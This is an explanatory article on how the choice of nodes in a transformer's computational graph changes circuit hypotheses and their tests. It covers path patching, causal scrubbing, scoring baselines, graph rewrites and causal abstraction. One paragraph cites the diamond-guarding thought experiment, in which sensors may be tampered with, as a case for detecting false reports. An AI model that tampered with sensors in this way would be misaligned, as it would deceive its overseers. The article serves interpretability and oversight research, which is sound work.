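# How the choice of nodes in a causal graph changes interpretability hypotheses and their tests

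## Background: a transformer as a graph, and how a circuit hypothesis is tested

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a neural network carry which information, and how those parts combine to compute the network's outputs. A typical finding is that certain components produce a behaviour and the rest do not matter for it. To test such a finding, researchers draw the network as a graph whose nodes stand for pieces of the computation and whose edges show which pieces feed into which. They then run the network while replacing the values of the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from another input, and measure how much the output changes, which should be very little if the finding is right.

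The same network can be drawn as many different graphs. A researcher can use one node for each layer, for each smaller unit inside a layer, or for each unit at each word of the text. All of these graphs compute the same function, but they allow different replacements. A claim that is easy to state on one graph may be impossible to state on another, and a claim that can be stated on both may get a different score on each.

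### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the experiments on this question use transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. At each token position, the network keeps a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities for the next token.

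A standard layer has two modules, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the residual stream $h_{\ell-1}$ enters layer $\ell$ and changes twice:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Applying this rule from the bottom of the network upwards gives the residual stream after $L$ layers as one long sum, the embedding plus everything that any module has added:

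$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Changing an early term in this sum also changes the later ones, because each layer computes its term from a residual stream that already contains the earlier layers' terms. The equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step. In networks such as GPT-2, which rescale just before each module, the rescaling can be treated as the module's first operation, so the sums stay exact. Researchers often call each module a layer, so "attention layer" usually means the attention module alone.

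An MLP works on each token position separately. It multiplies the vector there by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only attention moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head $r$ computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at every position. The match between the query at position $t$ and the key at position $t'$ sets a weight $A^r_{t,t'}$, and the weights for each query add up to 1. The head averages the values with these weights to get a short vector $z^r_t$, then multiplies it by its own output matrix $W_O^r$.

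Software usually handles the last step for all heads at once. It stacks the vectors $z^1, \ldots, z^{N}$ of the $N$ heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one wide matrix $W_O$. But a wide matrix times a stacked vector is the same thing as each block of the matrix times its own piece of the vector, added up:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} z^1 \\ \vdots \\ z^{N} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^{N}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} z^1 \\ \vdots \\ z^{N} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{r=1}^{N} W_O^r z^r$$

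So the output of an attention layer is exactly the sum of the outputs of its heads. (Some networks also add a vector that is the same on every input and can have its own node.) The heads in a layer all take the same residual stream as input, and none uses another's output. The arithmetic therefore gives no reason to prefer treating the layer as one node over treating its twelve heads as separate nodes.

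### One function, several graphs

A computational graph is a drawing of a computation in which nodes are functions or their values, and edges show which values feed which functions. The edges have directions and never form a loop. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a small residual network as their running example:

$$A(x) = f_0(x) + x, \qquad G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x)$$

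Its graph has a node for the input $x$, one for each of the layer functions $f_0$ and $f_1$, and one for each of the two additions. Suppose $f_0$ is an attention layer with two heads, $a$ and $b$. Since $f_0(x) = a(x) + b(x)$, a second graph can replace the $f_0$ node with one node for each head, each with an edge from $x$ and an edge to the addition $A$. The two graphs give the same output on every input, but a researcher can access $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ separately only in the second, because the first has no node for either value.

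A change of this kind, which leaves the network's output the same on every input, is called a rewrite. Dividing layers into heads is the most familiar example. A graph's granularity is how finely its nodes divide the network. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. If a hypothesis specifies which attention nodes matter, a graph with one node per layer allows $2^{12}$, or 4,096, hypotheses, while a graph with one node per head allows $2^{144}$, about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

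### Circuit hypotheses and the inputs that test them

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the computational graph whose nodes and edges together contribute to some behaviour. A circuit hypothesis is the claim that certain nodes, edges or paths account for the behaviour and that the rest do not matter. If the hypothesis is correct, replacing an unimportant node's value with its value from another input should not change the behaviour.

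Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write the simplest kind of hypothesis, one about nodes, as a tuple $(\mathcal{G}, \delta, S, D)$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the graph, $\delta$ measures the difference between two outputs, $S$ is the set of important nodes, and $D$ is a distribution over pairs of inputs. The graph is part of the hypothesis, so two researchers who point to the same heads on different graphs have, strictly, proposed different hypotheses, even if they describe their findings in the same words.

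The dataset is an ingredient too, because a component that is idle on one kind of text may be essential on another. Each pair in $D$ consists of a reference input $x_r$, whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain, and a counterfactual input $x_c$, which supplies the replacement values. The test runs the network on $x_r$, gives every unimportant node the value it has on $x_c$, and lets all later nodes compute as usual from whatever reaches them. If $f_1$ is the only unimportant node in the example above, the altered network computes

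$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = f_1(A(x_c)) + A(x_r)$$

and under the hypothesis this should equal $G(x_r)$. (The vocabulary is not uniform across the field. Barez and colleagues use "reference" for the replacement values, which is nearly the opposite.)

The choice of counterfactual inputs strongly affects what the test measures. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where the model should continue with a second, larger number. The model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when they added random noise to the input reaching one head, but was 88.0% when they instead gave the head a prompt containing a different number. They guess that the head helps to recognise that a number is present. If so, the head matters for why the model produces a number but not for why it produces a particular one,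 and only the second question can be tested when every counterfactual prompt contains a number.

A node's value can also be replaced with zero (zero ablation), with its average over the dataset (mean ablation), or with its value on another input from the dataset, usually one drawn at random (resample ablation). *Causal Scrubbing*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues for resampling because people who call a component unimportant usually mean that its value carries no information about the current input that the behaviour needs, not that the network would run just as well with the component deleted. A value from another real input removes the information about the current input while keeping the component within its normal range. The methods also differ when a node is split into pieces that sum to it. Replacing every piece with its zero or mean has the same effect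 as doing so for the whole node, but resampling each piece independently does not, because the values can come from different inputs.

Causal scrubbing, the test the post introduced, covers a richer kind of hypothesis. The researcher supplies a second, simpler graph and a map from its nodes to nodes of the network. Suppose a node of the simple graph checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, and the researcher maps it to node $A$ of the network. The test may then replace $A$'s value with its value on any other input that gives the same result for that check. For example, $A$'s values on inputs beginning with 5 and with 8 should be interchangeable. The researcher treats nodes outside the map as unimportant, so they can take values from any input. Path patching, the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, is the special case in which the researcher claims only where the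 computation happens, not what the nodes represent.

### Scores, and what counts as zero

Hardly any hypothesis about a real network passes perfectly, so researchers need a measure of how badly it fails. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the average difference between the original output and the altered one, and call it the average unexplained effect:

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c)\sim D}\left[\delta\left(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\right)\right]$$

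An AUE of 0.2 means little by itself. To give it a scale, they divide it by the average total effect (ATE), which is the difference that results from swapping the whole input:

$$\mathrm{ATE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c)\sim D}\left[\delta\left(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\right)\right], \qquad \text{proportion explained} = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathrm{ATE}(H)}\right) \times 100\%$$

The hypothesis that everything matters always scores 100%, because the test replaces nothing, and the hypothesis that nothing matters scores 0%. Scores can fall below zero because replacing some of the values can disturb the output more than replacing all of them.

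Redwood Research's causal scrubbing experiments use a related score, loss recovered. Loss is the usual measure of a network's error, and lower is better. With $L_{\text{orig}}$ for the loss of the original network, $L_{\text{test}}$ for its loss after the replacements and $L_{\text{base}}$ for the loss of some baseline,

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{test}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{orig}}} \times 100\%$$

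The two scores can disagree sharply because loss recovered allows an improvement on one input to offset damage on another. For example, if the original loss is 1 and the baseline loss is 3 on each of two inputs, and the replacements change the losses to 0 and 2, the average loss is still 1 and loss recovered is 100%. If $\delta$ is the absolute difference in loss, the AUE is 1 and the ATE is 2, so the proportion explained is 50%.

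Both percentages depend on which baseline is scored as 0%. Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The original network was almost perfect, with a loss of 0.0003. For the baseline, the researchers shuffled the correct labels among the network's answers, which gave a loss of 4.30. Testing their most detailed hypothesis raised the network's loss to 1.22, so the hypothesis recovered 72%. However, 26% of the strings were balanced, and a predictor that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have had a loss of only 0.573. With this constant predictor as the baseline, the same result becomes about −113%.

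The shuffled baseline is so high because the network is confident and the loss function penalizes confident errors heavily. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that when the denominator is very large, even a poor hypothesis scores near 100%, and they suggest a uniform guess or the class frequencies as a fairer zero. There is still a case for shuffling, because Redwood's researchers wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses, including how confident they are, and someone with no idea how those guesses relate to the inputs should expect the shuffled loss. In the PDF version of *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues concede that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treat it as an aid for comparing losses. It is useful for ranking hypotheses that share a network, a dataset and a baseline, but comparing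 a 72% from one paper with an 80% from another is much harder to defend.

A baseline can also depend on the graph. A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, studies induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. It measures how much performance drops when only those heads receive random other sequences and the rest of the network runs normally. This required first rewriting the network to separate the induction heads from the other heads in their layer, so the baseline can't be measured on a graph with one node per layer.

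A good score also does not show that the circuit is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set containing a majority of these components has an AUE of zero, whatever the others do, so the test shows that the chosen components are sufficient but cannot show that no others are involved.

### Two heads in one layer

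A layer with two heads is enough to show the effect of granularity. Each head outputs a single number, and the layer outputs their sum. On the reference input the heads output 3 and 1, so the layer outputs 4. On the counterfactual input they output −2 and 4, so the layer outputs 2. The behaviour to explain is the layer's output, and $\delta$ is the absolute difference. For simplicity, this pair of inputs is the whole dataset.

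| What the test replaces | First head | Second head | Layer output | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| The layer node | −2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| The second head only | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | −50% |
| The first head only | −2 | 1 | −1 | 5 | −150% |

With one node for the layer, only the first two rows are available, so the output is 4 or 2, the values the layer produces on the two inputs. With one node per head, a researcher can also replace the second head alone and get 7, which the layer produces on neither input. Moving from the reference to the counterfactual input lowers the first head's output by 5 and raises the second's by 3. These changes largely cancel when the whole layer is replaced, but not when only one head is.

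Suppose a researcher ignores any effect smaller than 2.5. On the coarse graph, the whole layer has an effect of 2, so it can be ignored. On the fine graph, the second head has an effect of 3, so it can't be ignored, even though it is part of that layer. Both results are valid. They differ because the first test keeps the two heads' values together, as they occur on a real input, while the second combines values from different inputs.

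This difficulty came up in Redwood Research's causal scrubbing posts of December 2022. A footnote there explains that all the unimportant nodes feeding the same node must take their values from one shared random input, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the graph had one input per attention layer or one per head. In their 2023 work on path patching, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues went further and used a single counterfactual input for every unimportant path in the network.

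## Rewriting the graph so that a claim can be stated

Suppose a researcher studying a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs suspects that head 3 is the only first-layer head that affects the keys of head 5 in the second layer. On a graph with one node per layer, a single edge runs from the first layer to the second, and the researcher has to call it important or unimportant. Calling it unimportant would contradict the suspicion, so the researcher has to call it important. But that label also fits the opposite hypothesis, that head 3 is the only first-layer head that doesn't matter. The test can't distinguish the two hypotheses because it replaces nothing when this edge is marked important.

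Suppose instead that every head has its own node, and each second-layer head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. With eight heads in each layer, this makes 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 edges between the layers. The researcher can then mark the edge from first-layer head 3 to the keys of second-layer head 5 as important, and the seven other edges into those keys as unimportant.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and Redwood Research both often rewrite a graph for this reason before testing a hypothesis on it. Redwood calls two graphs extensionally equal if they have the same outputs, and it accepts any rewrite that meets this condition. Most of the common rewrites take one line of algebra.

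### Heads, their inputs, and token positions

The split into heads, $\mathrm{Attn}(h) = \sum_r a_r(h)$, allows the claim that only some heads in a layer matter, but not yet a claim about keys. For that, the researcher has to look inside the head. At position $t$, a head with key vectors of length $d$ computes

$$a(h)_t = W_O \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, W_V h_{t'}, \qquad A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_{t'})}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

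The residual stream $h$ enters this formula three times, through the query, key and value matrices. The rewrite treats the three occurrences as separate inputs that happen to be equal:

$$a(h) = a(h^Q, h^K, h^V), \qquad h^Q = h^K = h^V = h$$

To test the claim about heads 3 and 5, the researcher leaves head 5's query and value inputs alone and changes only its key input. Write $e(x)$ for the embedding and $a_r(x)$ for the output of first-layer head $r$ on input $x$. The key input becomes

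$$h^K = e(x_r) + a_3(x_r) + \sum_{r \neq 3} a_r(x_c)$$

The first version of path patching depended on this cut. According to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to measure how one "sender" head affects the query, key or value input of later "receiver" heads.

A third cut divides the token vector by position, replacing the single node for $h$ with one node for each entry of $h = (h_1, \ldots, h_n)$. The researcher can then claim, for example, that a head uses only the token just before the current one. The formula for a head already allows this cut, because its sum over $t'$ has a separate term for each position.

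The cut by head is cleanest in models such as GPT-2, where every head has its own query, key and value matrices. In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention that saves memory when the model generates text. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads read each set. If $g(r)$ is the group that head $r$ belongs to, the layer's output at position $t$ is

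$$\sum_{r=1}^{32} W_O^r \sum_{t'} A^r_{t,t'}\, v^{g(r)}_{t'}$$

Each head keeps its own queries, attention weights and output matrix, so the outer sum still runs over heads and splitting the output by head remains exact. But heads share keys and values in groups of four, so a graph with one node for each set of queries, keys or values has 32 query nodes, 8 key nodes and 8 value nodes per layer. Replacing one key node affects all four heads in its group.

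To claim that an earlier head matters for the keys of one head in a group but not for those of its three neighbours, a researcher must first give each of the four heads its own copy of the key node. Copying the node doesn't change the model's output, but the test then runs the four heads on different keys, although the trained network has only one set of keys for all four. The claim also means something different than it would in GPT-2, where one head's key matrix can ignore a signal that another head's key matrix picks up. In a grouped layer the four heads share a key matrix, so if the signal affects the attention of only one of them, the difference must come from their queries. DeepSeek-V2, also from 2024, extends the sharing to all heads in a layer, computing their keys and values largely from one compressed vector per token.

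### Splits that the researcher chooses

Nothing in the architecture marks the next group of cuts. Let $P$ be the projection onto some subspace of an activation vector $h$, meaning the matrix that keeps the part of $h$ inside the subspace and drops the rest. Then

$$h = Ph + (I-P)h$$

Redwood Research uses this split to test claims that a particular subspace contains the feature of interest. The test keeps $Ph$ from the reference input and takes the remainder from another input.

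For example, suppose $h$ is (3, 4) on the reference input and (−1, 2) on the counterfactual one. If the researcher claims that the feature lies along the first coordinate, the later layers receive (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2). If the researcher claims that it lies along the diagonal (1, 1), the reference vector splits into (3.5, 3.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), the counterfactual remainder is (−1.5, 1.5), and the later layers receive (3.5, 3.5) + (−1.5, 1.5) = (2, 5). The two parts of the reference vector add up to (3, 4) whichever direction is chosen, so the algebra is not evidence for either claim, and the evidence has to come from what the later layers do with (3, 2) or (2, 5).

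A researcher may also have a formula $\varphi$ that predicts the activation from the input. The activation is then the prediction plus an error:

$$h(x) = \varphi(x) + \left(h(x) - \varphi(x)\right)$$

The claim is that the behaviour depends only on the information in the prediction. Suppose the formula predicts that a neuron's activation is twice the number in the prompt. If the activation is 20.5 on a prompt containing 10, the prediction is 20 and the error is 0.5. The test replaces this error with the error from another prompt, say −0.3, which sets the activation to 19.7. If the formula is poor, the error contains important information, and replacing it damages the output.

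Redwood recommends this split especially for claims about quantities rather than categories, because when a quantity is measured to several decimal places, there may be no other input with the same value to swap in.

Redwood also applies the idea to polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. In its toy model, one neuron has to handle two independent variables and outputs $(c x_1 + d x_2)^2$, when the target is a weighted sum of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. Expanding the square gives

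$$(c x_1 + d x_2)^2 = c^2 x_1^2 + d^2 x_2^2 + 2cd\,x_1 x_2$$

Each squared term depends on one variable, and $2cd\,x_1x_2$ is interference between the two. The hypothesis is that the squared terms explain the model's performance and the interference is noise, so the test replaces the interference with its value on another input chosen at random.

With $c = d = 1$ and a target of $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the model outputs 4 on the input (2, 0), which is correct, and 4 on (1, 1), where the answer is 2. Exchanging the interference terms changes the outputs to 6 and 2. This moves the error of 2 from (1, 1) to (2, 0), so the hypothesis passes on loss recovered, though it would do badly on the proportion explained. Redwood adds that the approach works only if the interference is unstructured. If the model partly compensates for it elsewhere, the hypothesis must describe that compensation too. The rewritten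 model also needs separate terms for every feature, so the explanation can become much larger than the network.

The last split in this group separates an activation's average over the dataset, $\mu$, from its deviation:

$$h(x) = \mu + \left(h(x) - \mu\right)$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the constant $\mu$ is unimportant by definition, because it is the same for every input. The claim is about the deviation, $h(x) - \mu$. Splitting the node doesn't change a resampling test, because replacing the deviation gives $\mu + (h(x_c) - \mu) = h(x_c)$, the same as replacing the whole node. The split does matter when the replacement value is zero, because setting the whole node to zero removes $\mu$, while setting only the deviation to zero is mean ablation, which leaves $\mu$ in place.

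### Copying and merging nodes

When different paths use one component's output in different ways, Redwood copies the component's node. The split into queries, keys and values is a case of this, since it makes three copies of the residual stream. Another is the small residual network $G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x)$, in which $A$ feeds both $f_1$ and the final addition. Replacing $A$ with its counterfactual value changes both terms and gives $G(x_c)$, exactly as if the researcher had swapped the whole input. With two copies of $A$, the researcher can claim that $A$ matters only through $f_1$, and the test computes

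$$f_1(A(x_r)) + A(x_c)$$

Treeification makes such copies throughout the graph, until every path has its own copy of the input.

A graph can also be rewritten by merging nodes. Suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the researcher claims that only their sum matters. On another input, the heads output 2 and 2, which also sum to 4. If one node holds the pair, $w = (u, v)$, the test can replace (3, 1) with (2, 2), and the sum stays at 4. If each head has its own node, the test may replace only the second head's value, which changes the sum to 3 + 2 = 5. The claim that only the sum matters is therefore a claim about the merged node.

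Merging variables is also part of the theory of causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple model match corresponding interventions on a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) treats it as one of the basic operations that make up such abstractions.

### Why equal outputs are not enough

Redwood describes rewriting as extremely expressive and reports that, with some care, it let its researchers run the experiments they intuitively wanted. It also permits rewrites that explain nothing. Any function on a finite set of inputs is extensionally equal to a lookup table, which lists the output for every input. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 at a time, so its table would need about $10^{4814}$ rows for the full-length inputs alone. The table is too large to build, but it is still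 a computational graph with a single node and the right outputs.

An even less informative rewrite is possible because researchers often include the loss in the graph. If a model performs perfectly, its loss is zero on every input, so a node that always outputs zero is an exact rewrite of the model and its loss together. Redwood accepts both examples as valid. Causal scrubbing checks whether a given interpretation is faithful, but it does not guarantee that the interpretation describes a mechanism.

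The problem can also arise by accident. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) built a graph that takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. They tested the hypothesis that it checks whether $x_0 > x_1$, with one node standing for the whole calculation. The loss was zero over 10,000 resamplings, a perfect result, although the graph never compares the digits directly. The two checks agree here because both numbers are positive. For $x_0 = -1$ and $x_1 = 2$, the first is true and the second false, so someone who used the hypothesis to predict the graph's output on negative numbers could be wrong.

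Scheurer and colleagues make the same point with sorting. Quicksort picks an element of the list, called the pivot, separates the smaller elements from the larger ones, and sorts each group. Mergesort sorts the two halves of the list and then merges them. Both return the same sorted list, so an interpretation with a single node labelled "sort" fits either. As a commenter on their post pointed out, causal scrubbing can still sometimes distinguish the algorithms, because an interpretation with nodes for the steps of one algorithm can fail if the network uses the other.

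Suppose the hypothesis is that a network runs mergesort, with one node for the sorted left half. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, this node should hold 1, 3. The test may replace its value with the one from 3, 1, 9, 7, which has the same left half. If the network runs mergesort, the replacement is also 1, 3 and the output is still 1, 2, 3, 4. Now suppose the network runs quicksort with the first element as pivot, and the node that the researcher labeled "sorted left half" actually holds the elements smaller than the pivot. It holds 1, 2 for the original list but only 1 for the other list. After the replacement, the network returns 1, 3, 4 without the 2, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong.

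An experiment by Scheurer and colleagues shows the same effect in a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order, $((x_0 + x_1) + x_2) + x_3$. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. All the orders give the same total, so a one-node interpretation could not have distinguished them. When the interpretation had a node for each partial sum, the loss was zero for the correct order and for the order with $x_0$ and $x_1$ swapped, which has the same partial sums. The other orders had higher losses, which rose with the number of incorrect partial sums. For comparison, shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2.

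The remedy is to make hypotheses more specific and to record which nodes each claim covers. Scheurer, in *All of Jérémy Scheurer's Comments + Replies*, agrees that this resolves the difficulty, but says it is easy to forget in practice when a function has an "obvious" algorithm. Redwood also prefers the more specific of two otherwise equal explanations, but leaves open how to measure specificity. Under its scoring, explanations don't score higher for being specific, and a one-node interpretation and a three-node one can both recover 100% of the loss.

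### Whether any graph is the right one

Since many graphs compute the same function, one may ask whether any of them is the network's real structure. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) set this choice of nodes aside as separate from the algorithms they were comparing. Jenny Nitishinskaya, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, objected in a comment that the choice is relevant. Nitishinskaya saw no reason to think that the usual way of drawing a network is privileged, or that attention heads are the right units. Redwood's researchers had often split a head's output into subspaces, or into a predicted function and an error.

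The linear parts of a transformer strongly support this view. A head multiplies its input by a value matrix $W_V$, averages over positions, and multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_V$ with $M W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$ leaves the head's output unchanged on every input. The coordinates of the vector between the two matrices are therefore arbitrary, and a graph with one node per coordinate would depend on how the weights happen to be stored.

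The nonlinear parts are less flexible. The softmax acts on each head's attention scores separately, and the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately. Mixing two heads' scores, or two neurons' inputs, before the nonlinear step generally changes the output in a way that no later matrix can undo. Heads and neurons are therefore real units of the calculation, but they need not be units of meaning, as in the example of the neuron that handles two variables at once.

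Jenner answered in *All of Erik Jenner's Comments + Replies* that if researchers may rewrite the graph as any extensionally equal one, they can state more hypotheses, but those hypotheses are no longer precise claims about the original computation. Jenner was unsure how much weight to give this objection, since the original computation might not have a canonical graph either.

The reciprocal example supports this objection, because a perfect score for $x_0 > x_1$ was compatible with a graph that never computes that comparison. But the objection is much weaker against the rewrites that researchers commonly use. Replacing the remainder of a projection, for instance, means adding $(I-P)(h(x_c) - h(x_r))$ to an activation that the network computes, and then running the network's own later layers. The result is a fact about the original network, whatever graph the researcher drew. A lookup table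 for the whole network has no intermediate values to change, so it doesn't allow this kind of intervention.

Nitishinskaya agreed that there might be no canonical graph. On this view, a graph is useful because it represents causal relationships and divides the network into smaller pieces that are easier to search and reason about. It may also help to think of hypotheses as predictions about behaviour. The original graph then matters less, but it still matters because predictions about new inputs can depend on the mechanism, as they do for negative numbers in the reciprocal example.

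Nitishinskaya also named an application in which researchers might want to forbid some rewrites. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond while sensors report whether it is still there, and the task is to notice when the sensors report a diamond for an unusual reason, such as tampering. Normally all the readings have one common cause, the diamond's presence. The network may represent that cause across many components, but not separately for each sensor. If a rewrite gives each sensor its own copy of the "diamond" node, the graph no longer distinguishes one real diamond from several separately faked readings. Rewrites that split the node therefore have to be forbidden for a detector that relies on the common cause.

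## Merging nodes: when one coarse node may stand for many fine ones

A single "diamond" node would stand for a representation spread over many components. Nearly every readable description of a network merges nodes like this, because nobody can follow a graph with a separate node for each of several thousand neurons. Merging is safe if the coarse node's value is enough to determine what happens downstream. The theory of causal abstraction formalizes this requirement as an equation.

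### Intervening and translating

The theory compares a detailed model $L$, such as a neural network, with a simple model $H$, such as the algorithm a researcher thinks the network carries out. Both are computational graphs. The researcher sorts the nodes of $L$ into groups, one for each node of $H$, and may leave some nodes out. For each group, a map translates the values of its nodes into a value of the matching node in $H$. These maps combine into a single map $\tau$, which translates a state of $L$ into a state of $H$.

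An intervention $i$ fixes all the nodes in one or more groups at chosen values. Its translation $\omega(i)$ fixes the matching nodes of $H$ at the translated values. Write $L_i$ for the values that all the nodes of $L$ take under the intervention, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ for those of $H$ under the translated one. Then $H$ is a causal abstraction of $L$ if, for every intervention that has a translation,

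$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result, while on the right they translate the intervention and then run the simple model. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, state the same condition for models with random variables, where both routes must give the same probability distribution. The grouping of nodes is a separate requirement. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the detailed model represents each variable of the simple one.

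A small network adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, satisfies the condition. Its task is to compare two pairs of objects and decide whether the relation is the same in both, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, the network computes

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad r = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

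$$y = |(p+q) - (r+s)|$$

An output of 0 means the two relations are the same, and 1 means they differ. The simple model has one node for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second pair matches, and an output that compares them. The neurons $p$ and $q$ form the group for the first pair. Their values (0, 0) map to "match", and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) map to "no match".

On the input 0, 0, 1, 1, both pairs match and the output is 0. If the researcher fixes $(p, q)$ at (0, 1), the output becomes 1. The translated intervention in the simple model sets the first pair to "no match" while the second still matches, so the relations differ and the simple model also outputs 1. Fixing $(p, q)$ at (1, 0) gives the same result. Both settings map to "no match", but merging them is harmless because the rest of the network uses only the sum $p + q$. No input produces (1, 1), so the map doesn't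 cover that setting and the simple model makes no prediction about it.

### The same two neurons in another network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that every abstraction of this kind consists of three operations. The researcher drops some nodes, merges others into one node that holds all their values as a list, and then merges values, so that several lists count as one. They illustrate the operations with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. After they drop one neuron, the network is

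$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q + x_1 + x_2)$$

with $p$ and $q$ as before. For the inputs 7 and 2, $p$ is 5 and $q$ is 0, so the output is (5 + 0 + 7 + 2)/2 = 7.

Merging $p$ and $q$ into a single node that holds the pair loses nothing. The last operation keeps only whether the first number is at least as large as the second, and the simple model then outputs the first number if so and the second if not. This gives the right answer on every input, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present it as an abstraction of the network. However, an intervention shows that the condition fails. On the inputs 2 and 1, the pair is (1, 0) and the output is 2. Suppose the researcher replaces the pair with (5, 0), its value on the inputs 7 and 2. Both pairs translate into "the first is at least as large", so the simple model still outputs 2, but the network outputs (5 + 0 + 2 + 1)/2 = 4.

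The merged value doesn't include the size of the gap between the numbers, and the final step of the network uses that size. Whether values can be merged therefore depends on what later nodes compute from them, and correct answers on ordinary inputs are not enough to show that they can be.

Merging nodes without merging their values is safer, but it can still produce an unusable graph. In the graphs that Schooltink and Zennaro study, an edge connects two clusters whenever an edge connects a member of one to a member of the other, and the result must not contain a loop. If a researcher merges a head in a transformer's first layer with a head in the third but keeps the second layer as a separate node, edges run in both directions between the two nodes, so there is no order in which to compute their values.

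### Setting cholesterol to "medium"

The problem with merged values is older than research on neural networks. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate it in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with a hypothetical medical example. Researchers observe that heart disease is related to total cholesterol and recommend diets that change it. Unknown to them, the total combines HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of the two is high.

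| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease, first version | Probability of heart disease, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first version, the question "what happens if we set total cholesterol to medium?" has no single answer. In the population that Spirtes and Scheines describe, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 48% have heart disease. Setting the total to medium could raise this to 80% or lower it to 10%, depending on which substance the treatment changes. They call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial of one drug would measure one of these effects, but its results would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could do the opposite.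 The honest answers are to give the whole range, to put probabilities on the ways of reaching the total, or to say that the effect is undetermined.

In the second version, both ways of reaching "medium" give a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so total cholesterol is a legitimate merged variable for predicting it. But the example includes another disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL, so the effect of "medium" on that disease is still ambiguous. A merger that is safe for one downstream variable can be unsafe for another, so a researcher who merges nodes in a network has to say which outputs the merged node is supposed to explain.

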